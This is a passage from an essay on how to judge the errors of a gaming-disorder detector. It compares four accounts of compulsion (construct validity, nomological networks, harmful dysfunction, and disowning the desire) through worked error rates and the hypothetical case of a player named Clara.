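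Some failures are obvious under any reasonable description, and doctors recognised blindness as a failure of the eye long before anyone knew about natural selection. Gaming is a harder case because nobody has identified the mechanism that is supposed to fail, and the laboratory tasks are too unreliable to show that it has failed in a particular player. For now, Wakefield's account is more useful for criticising diagnostic criteria than for counting a detector's errors.

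### Disowning the desire

Frankfurt's contrast between willing and unwilling addicts suggests judging a detector by another standard, whether the person disowns the desire after thinking about it. If that standard is right, a diagnosis is the wrong target for a detector. A willing addict may meet every criterion for gaming disorder, while someone who plays for three hours a week and wishes he didn't want to may meet only one.

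Suppose a detector flags exactly the 40 of 1,000 players whom clinicians diagnose. Fifteen of the 40 endorse their gaming, while 20 undiagnosed light players disown theirs. The detector makes no errors if diagnosis is the standard. If the standard is instead whether players disown their gaming, there are 45 cases, and the detector flags 25 of them, a sensitivity of 56%. It also flags 15 of the 955 non-cases, a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Making the detector better at predicting diagnoses could not remove these errors.

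The standard has the advantage of relying on the judgement of the only person who can say what he wants to want. But his answer may change. A player who has just lost for the sixth time at two in the morning may wish he had never seen the game, and on Saturday, winning with his friends, he may be glad he found it. If we treated Saturday's answer as the reflective one because he is calmer then, we would favour the times when playing isn't making him suffer.

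The detector can also influence the answer. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if a temporary influence changes people's scores a great deal, the scores are poor evidence of what those people are typically like. They give the example of telling people to answer honestly or to impress an employer. The exercise that made Instagram users rate themselves as more addicted is such an influence, although the study did not measure whether they disowned their desire to scroll.

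Researchers could test whether disowning the urge to play is a good standard for compulsion. They could ask players at random times over several weeks whether they wanted to be moved by the urge, and randomly introduce the question with a sentence about addiction, a sentence about hobbies, or nothing. If the answers depended more on the introduction than on the player, disowning would be a poor standard. If the introduction had little effect and most people answered consistently, disowning would be a better standard than its critics expect. Some players would still disown the urge on perhaps 12 of 20 occasions, and someone would have to decide how many occasions are enough to count as compulsion.

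Asking about an attitude may sometimes change the attitude as well as the report of it. A player who has never considered whether he wants his desire to play may form a view only because a researcher asks. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching for mental tests. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and his schoolwork, the test is measuring something real, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. In the same way, if a player says after the exercise that he disowns his gaming and then tries to change how he lives, the exercise probably changed his attitude, but if he changes only his answers, it probably biased them.

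A person can also disown a desire he could easily resist, so researchers trying to identify compulsion would still need evidence about control.

### What the four accounts imply about Clara

| Standard | The flag on Clara is a false positive if |
|---|---|
| A real attribute that causes the scores | Her control over playing is not impaired |
| A network of predictions | She behaves as the theory predicts of people who are in control |
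| Harmful dysfunction | No mechanism has failed, or the failure does not harm her |
| Disowning the desire | She endorses the desire on reflection |

Only the last row lets us judge the flag from what Clara has told us, and by that row the flag is wrong. The other three require facts that we can't get from the five signs or the 40 hours. Borsboom's definition also applies to the questionnaire as a whole, so the questionnaire could be valid and still misclassify her.

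Suppose researchers offer Clara a month's wages to stop playing the game for a month, and she accepts and stops easily. This is good evidence that she is in control, and it makes a failed mechanism less likely. Since she also endorses her life, the flag is probably a false positive on all four accounts. Researchers who disagree about what compulsion is could therefore interpret a detector's error rate among people like Clara in much the same way. They could estimate that rate by making the offer to a random sample of flagged and unflagged players who say they are content. Players who refused would remain unclassified, because they may simply like the game that much.

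Now suppose she accepts the money, sincerely tries to stop, and is playing again by the fourth day. If the detector is meant to find impaired control, the flag looks correct. On Wakefield's account, it is correct only if a mechanism has failed and her life counts as harmed, and the harm is debatable if she pays her rent and likes her days. If the detector is meant to find desires that people disown, the flag remains a false positive as long as she endorses hers, though the failed attempt may change her mind.

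Repeating the offer with many players could validate part of what a detector does. If people with higher scores failed more often across different games, sums of money and countries, that would be some evidence that the scores track control. The trial would not determine who counts as a case, but once someone has decided that, researchers can calibrate the cutoff to match.
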